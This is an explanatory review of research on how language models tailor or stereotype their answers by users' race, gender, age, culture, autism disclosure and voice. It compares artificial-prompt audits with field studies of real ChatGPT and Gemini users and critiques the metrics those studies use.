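Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how far each cue moved an answer from the one the model gave without any cue. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice in the United States, and compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels. The type of cue affected the shift in answers more than the race it signalled. The average correlation between shifts was about 0.66 for different types of cue signalling the same racial group, and about 0.98 for Black and white users signalled by the same type of cue.

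In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and task, one cue suggested that Black users got higher outcomes than white users and another suggested the reverse, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Results for gender were also contradictory in eight of the nine. An auditor using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference 32.4% of the time.

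One reason is that models recognise some cues much more readily than others. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user. Names have ranges because the results varied between lists of names.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
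| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Past conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

Another reason is that cues convey more than the user's identity. Names can suggest social class, past conversations make the prompt longer, and dialect changes the grammar of the question. OLMo never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. Something about the wording must have affected its answers, even though the researchers detected no guess about race.

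### Wrong guesses and irrelevant ones

In one of the 2025 conversations, Gemma misidentified a male user as a woman after he talked about clothing design. Users can correct such mistakes if they notice them, and developers can measure them by comparing the model's guesses with what users say about themselves.

A system can also be right about who the user is and then use that information where it is irrelevant. In Weeber and colleagues' tests, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, although the questions already described the job and the applicant's qualifications. These users had stated their age, so better guessing would not have helped. To find these errors, a developer has to decide which questions identity should affect, and that can be difficult. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but can be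 signs of a heart attack in women. Yan and colleagues warn that removing signals of age could take away useful protection for children.

Correcting a model's wrong guess about a user's identity can make the model more likely to use that identity where it is irrelevant. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered models towards users' stated identity, the models also mentioned it more often in their answers. Users want this in a story about their own culture, but perhaps not in mortgage advice. And if an answer changes because of the user's dialect or an earlier conversation about job hunting, the model may not have made a guess about identity that the user could correct.

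## Adapting answers to a culture, and what individuals lose

Developers who want a chatbot to suit people in Egypt or Japan can specify the country instead of leaving the model to infer it from names and hobbies. The simplest method is to put the country, or a short demographic profile, in the prompt. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), for example, uses one prompt that asks for values "widely shared" in a culture, "avoiding stereotypes". A second prompt describes a single respondent and tells the model to answer as that person without claiming that the profile determines their beliefs. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common types of prompt, which combine three roles ("You are a…", "Think of a…" or an interview) with three ways of signalling the group (a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", a list of attributes, or a name such as Ms Garcia).

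A developer can also write the whole prompt in the local language, hoping that a Japanese prompt, for example, will lead the model to answer with values common in Japan. The most expensive method is to train the model on answers from people in different groups, so that it learns how their views differ.

Any of these methods could bring a model's answers closer to a country's average without making them fit a particular person who lives there. Most tests measure only how well the answers fit the group.

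### The values models express by default

In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages, each paired with one country or region. They tested the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, between November 2024 and April 2025. Thirty-nine questions came from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire that grew out of research on employees of a large international company.

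The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. Of the countries studied, their answers leaned towards those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The pattern was much the same for American, European and Chinese models. Tao and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that the answers of five GPT models were closest to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

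A model's default answer isn't always clear. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked GPT-4 how important leisure was in its life, it sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", with the explanation that an AI doesn't need leisure. They therefore based their main results on prompts that told the model to answer as a human.

Default answers also suit some groups within a country better than others. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked 23 models to rate the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness of texts without a profile, most models' ratings were closer to those of white raters than to those of Black or Asian raters, and every model's ratings were closest to those of people with a college degree. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also found that most of nine models were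 closer to white raters on politeness and offensiveness. These differences are a good reason to try adapting answers.

### Whether prompts reach the group

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared prompts in the local language with prompts that asked for the perspective of, say, "a Japanese person". They ran each combination of model, prompt, country and question 12 times and collected 332,640 responses. Naming the culture brought answers closer to those of people in the country than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. With every type of prompt, answers still leaned towards the four favoured countries.

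Some answers were caricatures. When the researchers asked Gemini to answer as a Dutch person, it gave leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields as its ideal job. Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade".

Language is an imperfect signal of culture, partly because translation can change the question. The English survey question is about casual sex, the German version is about sex with frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version is about sex outside a formal relationship. A model could answer the three versions differently without adapting to anyone's culture.

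Newer models respond to prompts in a similar way. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four of them on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries. They measured the gap between a model's default answer in English and the answers people gave, then checked whether each prompt narrowed it. The table converts their results into the percentage of the gap each prompt removed. Negative figures mean the gap grew.

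| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the local language only | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
| States the user's country | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| Asks the model to answer as a person from that country | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| Asks the model to predict how a person from that country would answer | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

These percentages understate the prompts' success. Even a perfect prompt would leave some of the gap, because a single answer can't match a country where people disagree. But the rows can still be compared, and GPT-5.4 evidently has information about other countries' values that affects its answers much more when the prompt asks for a prediction than when the user only says where they live.

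A chatbot may be right to behave this way, since a user who mentions living in Jordan has not asked to hear what most Jordanians think and may disagree with them. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether the model's answer should change in this case.

The improvements were largest on subjects such as religion, gender roles and work. Models did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. Religion is also one of the topics on which countries differ most, so information about the country can improve a model's answers more there.

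### How far to trust these tests

Adding a country to a prompt might change an answer simply because the prompt is different. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving four models either culturally relevant cues or irrelevant ones, which served as a placebo. The models answered some questions that should depend on culture and some that should not. All except GPT-4 (Llama 3, Mistral v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo) changed their answers significantly with both kinds of cue and on both kinds of question. Not every change was a mistake, because some of the questions meant to be neutral were culturally sensitive.

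*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports a similar check on newer models, including GPT-4o. Demographic details had more systematic effects than irrelevant ones, but some irrelevant details changed the answers more. A study that counts only how often answers change could therefore mistake noise for cultural adaptation. Wedgwood and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this error, because irrelevant text is unlikely to repeatedly move answers towards the right country.

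In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test three assumptions behind such research, one of which is that a model's answers are stable. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

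A model that matches a culture on a few dimensions, such as individualism, may not match it on others. One study grouped 65 countries by their scores on one or two of six dimensions and compared the result with groups based on all six. The match was close to chance for both the models' answers and real people's, so the problem lies more with short questionnaires than with AI.

The third assumption is that prompts can make a model answer like people from a chosen country. Khan and colleagues found that the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the gap between different countries' answers. With a prompt optimised on real survey data, the ratio was 1.94. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's views than a model is.

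The lower ratio, 1.94, is weaker evidence against the model than it appears if, as seems likely, the human answers are national averages. Averages are close together because individual differences cancel out. Suppose 10% of the variance lies between countries and 90% within them. A citizen's answers would then typically be about 2.1 times as far from their own country's average as two countries' averages are from each other (the square root of 90 ÷ 20). A model that perfectly imitated one citizen would therefore have a ratio close to 1.94. A ratio of 6.14 is much too high to be explained this way.

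The same paper shows how easily a test can create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, based on forced choices between two options. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when Khan and colleagues repeated the comparisons without a neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time when they added that option.

### Training separate components for different groups

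Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. In *CUMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to process the same question differently for different people. They argue that training one set of weights on conflicting values leads to "mean collapse". If half of the people in the data say religion is very important and half say it doesn't matter, the model may learn an in-between answer that suits neither group.

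CuMA, short for Cultural Mixture of Adapters, works in four steps:

1. It turns the user's profile into a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A separate language model converts this into a list of numbers, *e*, so that similar profiles get similar lists.
2. At each adapted layer of the main model, a component called a router combines *e* with *h*, the numbers that represent the text so far. It multiplies the combined list by a table of learned weights, which gives a score for each of eight small add-on networks, or adapters.
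3. The router keeps the two adapters with the highest scores and gives them weights *g* that add up to 1.
4. The layer adds the adapters' outputs to its usual output:

new output = W₀h + g₁B₁A₁h + g₂B₂A₂h

W₀ contains the original model's weights, which stay fixed. Training adjusts the router and the two small matrices, A and B, that make up each adapter. The router learns which profiles should share adapters, so nobody has to assign one to Thailand or to Buddhists. An extra term in training discourages it from sending every profile to the same few adapters. When the researchers plotted which adapters the model used for 65 countries, the countries formed clusters that resembled familiar cultural regions.

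On questions from the World Values Survey, Llama 3.1 8B picked the respondent's real answer 32.4% of the time without adaptation and 37.1% with a demographic prompt. Ordinary training of all its weights raised this to 45.3%, and CuMA reached 50.5%. CuMA also predicted the distribution of people's answers more accurately. With another small model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 48.1% for profiles left out of training.

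In the Qwen model, CuMA beat ordinary training by 5.1 percentage points. Removing the profile from the router lowered its score by 3.6 points, so most of that advantage depended on the profile.

The theory behind CuMA is harder to accept. It assumes that groups form separate clusters, so the squared distance between two groups' averages, divided by the variance within groups, should be well above 1 per dimension. In the survey results described earlier, 31% of the variance in views on sexuality lay between countries, the highest share of any topic. That gives an average ratio of about 0.9 for two random countries (2 × 31 ÷ 69). This doesn't refute the theory, because Sun and colleagues define the condition for a model's internal representations, not for survey answers. But CuMA may work simply because it has more capacity to learn from profiles, even if cultures overlap heavily.

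### When a profile moves answers away from the group

Occhipinti and colleagues also tested whether giving a model a demographic profile brings its judgments closer to those of the group described. The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters and included versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. For each text, the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each of five ratings. They then used the earth mover's distance to measure how far these probabilities were from the ratings of real group members.

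This measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The table uses the comment from the earlier example that four women rated differently for offensiveness, and compares their ratings with those Llama 3.1 70B gave when prompted to answer as a woman. Each figure is the share of ratings at or below that point on the scale.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
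|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The differences add up to 1.30. The researchers divide this total by 4, the largest possible on a five-point scale, and subtract the result from 1. This gives a score of about 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Profiles had almost no effect on the average score of instruction-tuned models, the kind that chatbots use, but they brought the models' answers closer to those of white raters and men, and further from those of Black and Asian raters and women. The losses were concentrated in the offensiveness task, and no minority group had a loss on politeness. On offensiveness, telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its score against Black raters by 0.074. For Black women, the loss was 0.087.

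Exaggerated group differences explain the offensiveness results. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but giving the models a Black profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the worse the model's score became, with a correlation of −0.93.

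A profile can also help for the wrong reason, as it did with politeness ratings. Without profiles, the models rated emails 0.38 for politeness on average, while people rated them 0.58. Most profiles raised the models' ratings and so improved their scores. Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than the average rater did, but the Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average.

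Base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, did better. Profiles improved the scores of 10 of the 11, and the average effect was positive for every group. Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may cause the uneven results, but they do not identify which part of that training is responsible. The tests used three English rating tasks and open models of moderate size, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

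### From the group to the individual

A model could match a group perfectly and still misjudge most of its members. *To Generate or Discriminate?* (Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) used data from 50 readers in India, Mexico and the United States who had marked the parts of English book reviews they didn't understand. Four models, including GPT-4o, predicted what readers would mark. The models' predictions agreed with each other more than the readers' marks did. All four models predicted that "FDA", the American drug regulator, would confuse readers, even those whose histories suggested they knew American culture well.

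Zhong and colleagues studied this problem in more detail, using the survey answers of 1,000 people. They gave seven models a profile of each person, with details such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. The models then answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey, five on each of 11 topics. They also recorded each model's default answers, given without a profile.

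They measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over all 1,000 people. For the homogenisation rate, they first found each group's centroid, the median answer of its members to each question. The rate is the share of people for whom

distance(model's answers, centroid) < distance(person's own answers, centroid)

Replacing each person's answers with those of a random member of the same group gives a rate of about 50%, which Zhong and colleagues call the human baseline.

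They also measured whether models exaggerate the differences between groups, by dividing the distance between groups in the model's answers by the distance in people's real answers. A ratio above 1 means the model makes groups look more different than they are. The homogenisation rates and ratios in the table are averages over six ways of dividing people into groups.

| Model | Accuracy without profile | Accuracy with profile | Homogenisation rate with profile | Ratio of group differences with profile |
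|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 1.03 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 1.46 |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. To check whether group membership contributed to the homogenisation in these models, the researchers shuffled the group labels among the 1,000 people 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. In all five models, and for all six kinds of group, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled rates. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models became more accurate by stereotyping people rather than modelling them as individuals.

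### What a high homogenisation rate means

The profiles contained no information about people's values beyond what their labels suggested, so a good model should produce answers close to the centroid, which is the best guess from a label alone. Working out roughly how four imaginary predictors would score helps show what the measures reward.

| What the predictor gives each person | Homogenisation rate | Ratio of group differences |
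|---|---|---|
| The person's own answers | 0% | 1 |
| The answers of a random member of their group | About 50% | About 1 |
| Their group's typical answers | Almost 100% | 1 |
| The whole population's typical answers | Almost 100% | 0 |

A perfect predictor scores 0% because its answers are exactly as far from the centroid as the person's own, so the "human baseline" of 50% is not a target. In the example about staying close to home, guessing a random member's answer instead of the group's mean would double the average squared error from 9 to 18. This would preserve the group's diversity but get individuals' answers wrong more often.

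A predictor that gave everyone the population's typical answers would use no labels, so it could not stereotype anyone. But it would have a very high homogenisation rate, because people usually differ from their group much more than the group differs from the population. With 55 questions like the one about home, the squared distance from a group's centroid would be 55 for the population's typical answers and would average 495 for a member's own answers.

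A low rate is not necessarily good either. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, but its profile-based answers were less accurate than its default ones. Its answers were far from the centroid probably because they were erratic.

The shuffling test shows that the labels influenced the answers, as the researchers intended. A model that used the labels correctly could also pass the test, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

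Exaggerated differences between groups are better evidence of a fault. Having only someone's labels justifies guessing their group's typical answers, but not more extreme ones. Four models had ratios between 1.40 and 1.77, and one of them, Qwen2.5 7B, also became less accurate on average when it received profiles. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, had a ratio of 0.95. Its homogenisation rate of 80.8% may mostly reflect how any competent predictor would answer with only labels to go on. An average ratio close to 1 could still hide mistakes about particular groups, like the one about Asian raters and politeness.

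Zhong and colleagues also report that answers from six of the seven models varied less within groups than people's did, with a spread between 49% and 75% of the real spread. But even an unbiased model's answers would be expected to vary less than people's. If the other labels in the profile explained 10% of the variance within a group, the best predictions would have only 32% of the real spread (the square root of 0.10). On that assumption, the models' answers varied more than the best predictions would, and some of the variation was unrelated to the person.

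It is also unclear how much the profiles helped. Qwen2.5 7B's default answers, which were the same for everyone, had a correlation of 0.599 with people's own answers, and the best result with profiles was 0.617. The correlation can be high without any knowledge of the individual, because almost everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others. The published formula also compares option numbers directly, even though some questions have four options and others have ten, which may raise the correlation further.

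A fairer baseline would give everyone the survey's typical answers. A model's default answers only approximate these, so this baseline would probably score above 0.599 and might match the best result with profiles. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the most common answers similarly beat GPT-4o.

### Replacing the profile with a conversation

A model is stereotyping in the narrow sense if it keeps giving a group's typical answers after a person has provided better evidence. Zhong and colleagues studied this by replacing profiles with conversations. GPT-5 played each of the 1,000 people in one chat about careers and another about investments, each lasting up to five rounds. The seven models then read a conversation and answered the survey as if they were the user.

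The homogenisation rate fell in every model, from an average of 66% to 44%. It fell from 80.8% to 32.4% in GPT-5.1, but only from 83.2% to 71.7% in Qwen2.5 72B. The ratio of group differences also fell, and stayed above 1 in only two models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short list of labels triggers a stereotype, while a conversation presents the same facts alongside details about the individual.

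However, GPT-5 invented those details from the profile. They could make a simulated user more distinctive, but they contained no evidence about the survey respondent's values. The answers therefore moved away from the group's without moving closer to the respondent's. In four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, accuracy was lower after either kind of conversation than with no information at all.

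The instructions differed too. The prompt with a profile told the model to tailor its answer to the user's situation, while the prompt after a conversation told it to adopt the user's perspective. Wedgwood and colleagues' results show that such differences in wording can matter, so the format of the information may not explain the whole effect.

Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between people and chatbots, which did contain evidence about the people who took part. Three of the four models gave answers further from the group centroids after reading the conversation than after reading a profile. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference could have been due to chance. But the researchers measured only the distance from the centroids, which would also increase if long conversations made the models' answers more erratic, so the check doesn't show that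 the answers fitted these 80 people any better.

A small experiment with GPT-5.1 came closer to testing how a model uses real evidence about a person. Along with the profile, the model received a few statements based on the person's own survey answers, such as that they strongly valued family. The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the statements reinforced the stereotype, since values are correlated with group membership. The statements could also have corrected some of the model's odder guesses, bringing its answers closer to both the group's and the person's. Measuring accuracy would distinguish between these explanations, but they report only the homogenisation rate.

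## Stereotyped recommendations in tests and in everyday use

People ask chatbots for advice on where to study, where to live or whether to go to a party more often than they ask them to answer a values survey in someone else's place. Group stereotypes can affect this advice too, but studies using artificial requests have found far larger effects than studies of the answers chatbots gave in people's own accounts.

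### Lists of universities and neighbourhoods

Kantharuban and colleagues, who came up with the example of the student and the historically Black colleges, tested it in February 2025 with about 120,000 artificial requests. They used seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Half of the requests asked for recommendations of five American universities, and the rest for five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. The requests also included details such as test scores or a monthly budget, to reduce the need to infer a user's ability or income from their race.

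Some requests contained no sign of race. Others included wording from a dialect, a mention of a sport, club, job or hobby associated with one group, or a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". The researchers asked the models for stereotypical dialect features and associations, and dropped any that came up for several groups.

They scored each list by how common the user's own group was in the recommended places:

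mean share = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Here *s* is the fraction of people in a place who belong to the group, and *n* is the number of places on the list. If four universities on a list are 5% Black and the fifth is 85% Black, the mean share is 21%. A single historically Black college can therefore change the score substantially.

The table shows the results for universities, averaged over the seven models.

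| Cue in the request | White users | Black users | Hispanic users | Asian users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| Dialect | 79.2% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| Associated activity or group | 81.0% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 4.7% |
| Explicit statement of race | 81.3% | 27.6% | 32.4% | 8.6% |

The changes down each column are more reliable than the percentages themselves. The first row adds up to 103%, so the categories seem to overlap, and an Asian share of 4% is surprisingly low for lists that favour famous universities.

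Stating their race roughly tripled the score for Black and Hispanic users. These users may have wanted this, since "keep in mind" sounds like a request to take race into account. The smaller effect of activities is harder to defend, because a student who mentions a club hasn't asked for that. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended were 12.5% Black on average without a cue and 19.7% Black after a mention of a stereotypically Black job, hobby or amenity. But the models had supplied these associations themselves, so the test used the cues most likely to trigger a stereotype. Dialect had little effect.

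When users did state their race, the models sent them to a narrow range of places. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is low when a few neighbourhoods get most of the recommendations:

diversity = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) ÷ log d

Each *p* is one neighbourhood's share of all recommendations, and *d* is the number of neighbourhoods. The score is 0 if a model always names the same neighbourhood and 1 if it names all neighbourhoods equally often. For Black users, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.53, while the real distribution of Black residents scores 0.77. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contain 7.8% of the three cities' Black population. Users of the other races also got narrow lists. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so an ordinary chatbot would probably vary its lists more.

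The reasons the models gave for their choices also varied by race. When requests differed only in dialect, answers to Hispanic students were more likely to describe admissions as "lenient", and answers to Black students were more likely to mention part-time "work". When students stated their race, the models mentioned science and technology more often to Asian students and agriculture more often to Black students. The mentions of agriculture may come from the names of some historically Black institutions, such as Florida Agricultural and Mechanical University. The method picks out words that are unusually common for one group, so it can pick up words that appear only in names.

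Group labels can affect work that users don't think of as advice. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 build 800 websites for users who gave only a name and an age. Online shops built for women had fewer files and less JavaScript than those built for men, although the requests were otherwise identical. Older users' personal sites were more likely to include a photo gallery. A user can easily delete a gallery, but would have to compare the code with someone else's to discover that a shop was simpler than it might have been. When 20 people then built sites with their own ChatGPT accounts, they mostly thought of personalisation as affecting content, not design or code.

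### Social advice for autistic users

Some autistic people tell chatbots about their autism in the hope of more relevant advice. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested what happens when they do. The researchers chose 12 common stereotypes about autistic people and wrote a dilemma for each. In the dilemma for introversion, a user who is tired after work asks whether to join colleagues for drinks. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, produced 120 variations of each dilemma and gave 345,000 answers.

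To check that each dilemma was relevant to its stereotype, the researchers first compared the advice given to users who said they had the trait with the advice given to users who said they had the opposite trait. The advice differed significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. They then compared the advice given to users who said they were autistic with the advice given to users who didn't mention autism, and it differed significantly in 36 of the 72.

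The largest changes were in the dilemmas about social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku told autistic users to decline 74.4% of the time and other users 15.5% of the time. On average, the six models were about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining if the user was autistic. Most models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and new experiences. Disclosing autism had almost no effect in the dilemmas about low intelligence, honesty or meanness.

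These changes could mean that the models treated "autistic" as another word for "introverted". If so, autism and introversion should have changed the advice most in the same dilemmas. This was partly true of Claude, with a correlation of 0.55 for the invitations. But across all 12 stereotypes, the average correlation for each model was only 0.01 to 0.33, and for dating and confrontation the two patterns had little in common. The models may instead be cautious with anyone who discloses a diagnosis. The correlations could also be low because the models answered each version of a dilemma only ten times, which makes the comparison noisy.

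More cautious advice isn't necessarily worse, since an exhausted person may be right to go home. The researchers showed some of the results to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. Another appreciated the caution and preferred not to be pushed into something that led to burnout. Some found the same kind of advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another. One participant objected that the AI "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

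Several participants thought the models were biased when they saw charts comparing the two sets of answers, but became more sympathetic after reading a model's explanation, which might mention the user's comfort. In ordinary use, people see only the explanation. An autistic user who gets a kind, well-argued suggestion to stay at home cannot tell that the model would have told someone else to go.

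Most participants said they would still disclose their autism if they wanted this sort of advice. Some preferred to describe specific traits instead, such as finding social situations difficult.

### When a voice reveals age or gender

In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) used synthetic voices to test eight models that process speech directly. They considered tailoring appropriate only when the user requested it.

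In the personalisation test for gender, the model had instructions to use the speaker's voice and chose between options such as the men's and women's versions of the same watch. In the stereotyping test, the request did not call for tailoring, and the model chose between a continuation that fitted a stereotype of the speaker's group and one that contradicted it. The balance score was 100 if the model chose both kinds equally often and 0 if it always chose the same kind.

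The three models that personalised best by gender were DeSTA2.5 (73% correct), MOSS-Audio (68%) and Qwen3-Omni (61%). They also had the three lowest balance scores, between 73 and 75. The other five models scored between 81 and 92 for balance but were right only 50% to 54% of the time in the personalisation test, about the same as guessing. Ambilduke and colleagues found a similar but weaker trade-off for age.

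A low balance score doesn't always mean that a model responded to the voice. Qwen3-Omni chose the stereotypical continuation for 61% of female speakers and the anti-stereotypical one for 61% of male speakers, so it apparently tended to choose the same continuations whoever was speaking. MOSS-Audio and DeSTA2.5 did respond somewhat to the speaker's gender, so these two models are better, though limited, evidence for the trade-off.

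Stating the speaker's gender or age in text had clearer effects. When the prompt gave the speaker's gender, seven of the eight models personalised correctly more than 95% of the time, and stereotypical choices rose by 4.7 percentage points for women and 3.4 for men. Stating that a speaker was elderly raised stereotypical choices by an average of 20.1 points. In Qwen3-Omni, they rose from 53.1% to 85.3%.

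A model can also look fair because it fails to detect the speaker's demographic group. Voxtral recognised only 13.4% of elderly voices as elderly, and with the voice alone it chose stereotypical continuations for elderly speakers about half the time. That share rose to 75.7% when the prompt stated their age.

### What people want and what their own chatbots give them

All these results come from artificial users, but Wang and colleagues studied real users in the survey of 1,200 Americans mentioned earlier and in a field study of 800 more. Both studies took place in April and May 2025 and included equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

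Each survey participant saw 20 of the 60 requests and said which ones a chatbot should personalise, and on what basis. Black participants wanted it to consider their race in 16.7% of requests, compared with 11.1% for white participants. Women wanted it to consider their gender in 23.0% of requests, compared with 19.9% for men. The shares were higher for some subjects. For film recommendations, 37% of participants wanted their gender considered, and for haircuts, 25% wanted their race considered.

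The chatbot appeared to some participants as a white woman called Kate and to others as a Black woman called Imani. Both Black and white participants wanted more race-based tailoring when the chatbot's face did not match their own race. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the face as a sign of whom the system was designed for.

In the field study, 400 people used their own ChatGPT accounts and 400 their own Gemini accounts. They turned personalisation on, pasted in 13 standard questions and sent back the answers. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o mini, and Gemini ran Gemini 2.0 Flash.

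For seven of the questions, the researchers could compare the chatbots' answers with what survey respondents wanted. They measured personalisation as the average share of a user's recommendations that were not among the five most common. For example, if each of the five most common films went to 80% of users, the score would be 20%. By this measure, the chatbots mostly personalised more than people wanted. But a chatbot can give two people different films by chance, which the score counts as personalisation. It is also unclear whether a 40% score should match 40% of people wanting personalisation.

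The two exceptions were cuisines and dating apps, where people got less personalisation than they wanted. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who got an answer, and Ethiopian food to four. It recommended an app aimed at queer people to 14 of 77 queer users, and BLK, an app for Black singles, to 6 of 189 Black users. It also recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom were queer men.

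The researchers counted how often the chatbots recommended each item to men and to women, or to Black and to white users, and calculated the distance between the two sets of counts. They then shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to see how large a distance chance would produce. Most of the 22 planned comparisons showed no significant difference for either chatbot. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, as one would expect.

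Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods to men and women. The cards it suggested to men had slightly higher annual fees, and the neighbourhoods had slightly higher household incomes. Wang and colleagues describe these gaps as minimal but point out that American law restricts targeting by gender in advertisements for housing and credit. It is unclear who got the better advice, since a card with a higher fee may offer better rewards or just cost more. The men and women in the study also had different chat and search histories, so Gemini could have been responding to something in those, such as an earlier question about salaries, rather than to gender.

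### Why the tests and the field study disagree

Wang and colleagues also tested artificial users on the same two models as in the field study, so the contrast between the results doesn't come from a difference in models. GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every artificial user who said "Keep in mind that I am Black" and to 6% of those who said the equivalent sentence for white users. It recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no men, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98% of men and no women. Gemini's results were almost as extreme. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to one of 400 users, half of whom were Black. Even if that one user was Black, the true rate among Black users was probably below 3%.

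An artificial request differs from its comparison only in the cue, so researchers can be confident that the cue caused any change in the recommendations. They can also repeat the request thousands of times and test situations that would rarely arise in a field study. But they can't tell from these tests how often real users give such a cue. Someone who ends a request for films with "keep in mind that I am Black" is almost asking for films like *Black Panther*. Less direct cues usually have smaller effects, as Weeber and colleagues also found.

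A field study shows which recommendations people received, but not why. In many cases, the chatbot may have had no information about the user's race, since 40% of the ChatGPT users had no saved memories. The absence of race-based recommendations is therefore weak evidence that the model would ignore race if it had that information, just as Voxtral's balanced answers were weak evidence that it would ignore age. With 400 users per chatbot, the study could also have missed small differences between groups. Finally, its 13 questions included no personal details, whereas someone seeking advice for themselves would usually explain their situation.

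Together, these results suggest that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash could produce strongly stereotyped recommendations but rarely did so when ordinary users asked short questions. An auditor who relied only on the artificial requests would have greatly overestimated the problem, and Wang and colleagues worry that a company could then overcorrect and remove tailoring that people want. But the field study alone might have missed the stereotypes, which could matter as soon as a chatbot learns more about its users.

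That may already have happened. The field study covers chatbots from spring 2025, when ChatGPT personalised its answers mainly from a short list of saved memories. It has since drawn more heavily on past chats, and newer models may handle the extra information better or worse. Zhong and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5.1, recommend that a chatbot's memory keep its history of exchanges with a person rather than demographic labels. They warn that stereotyping could return if a long memory gradually shrinks to a demographic summary.

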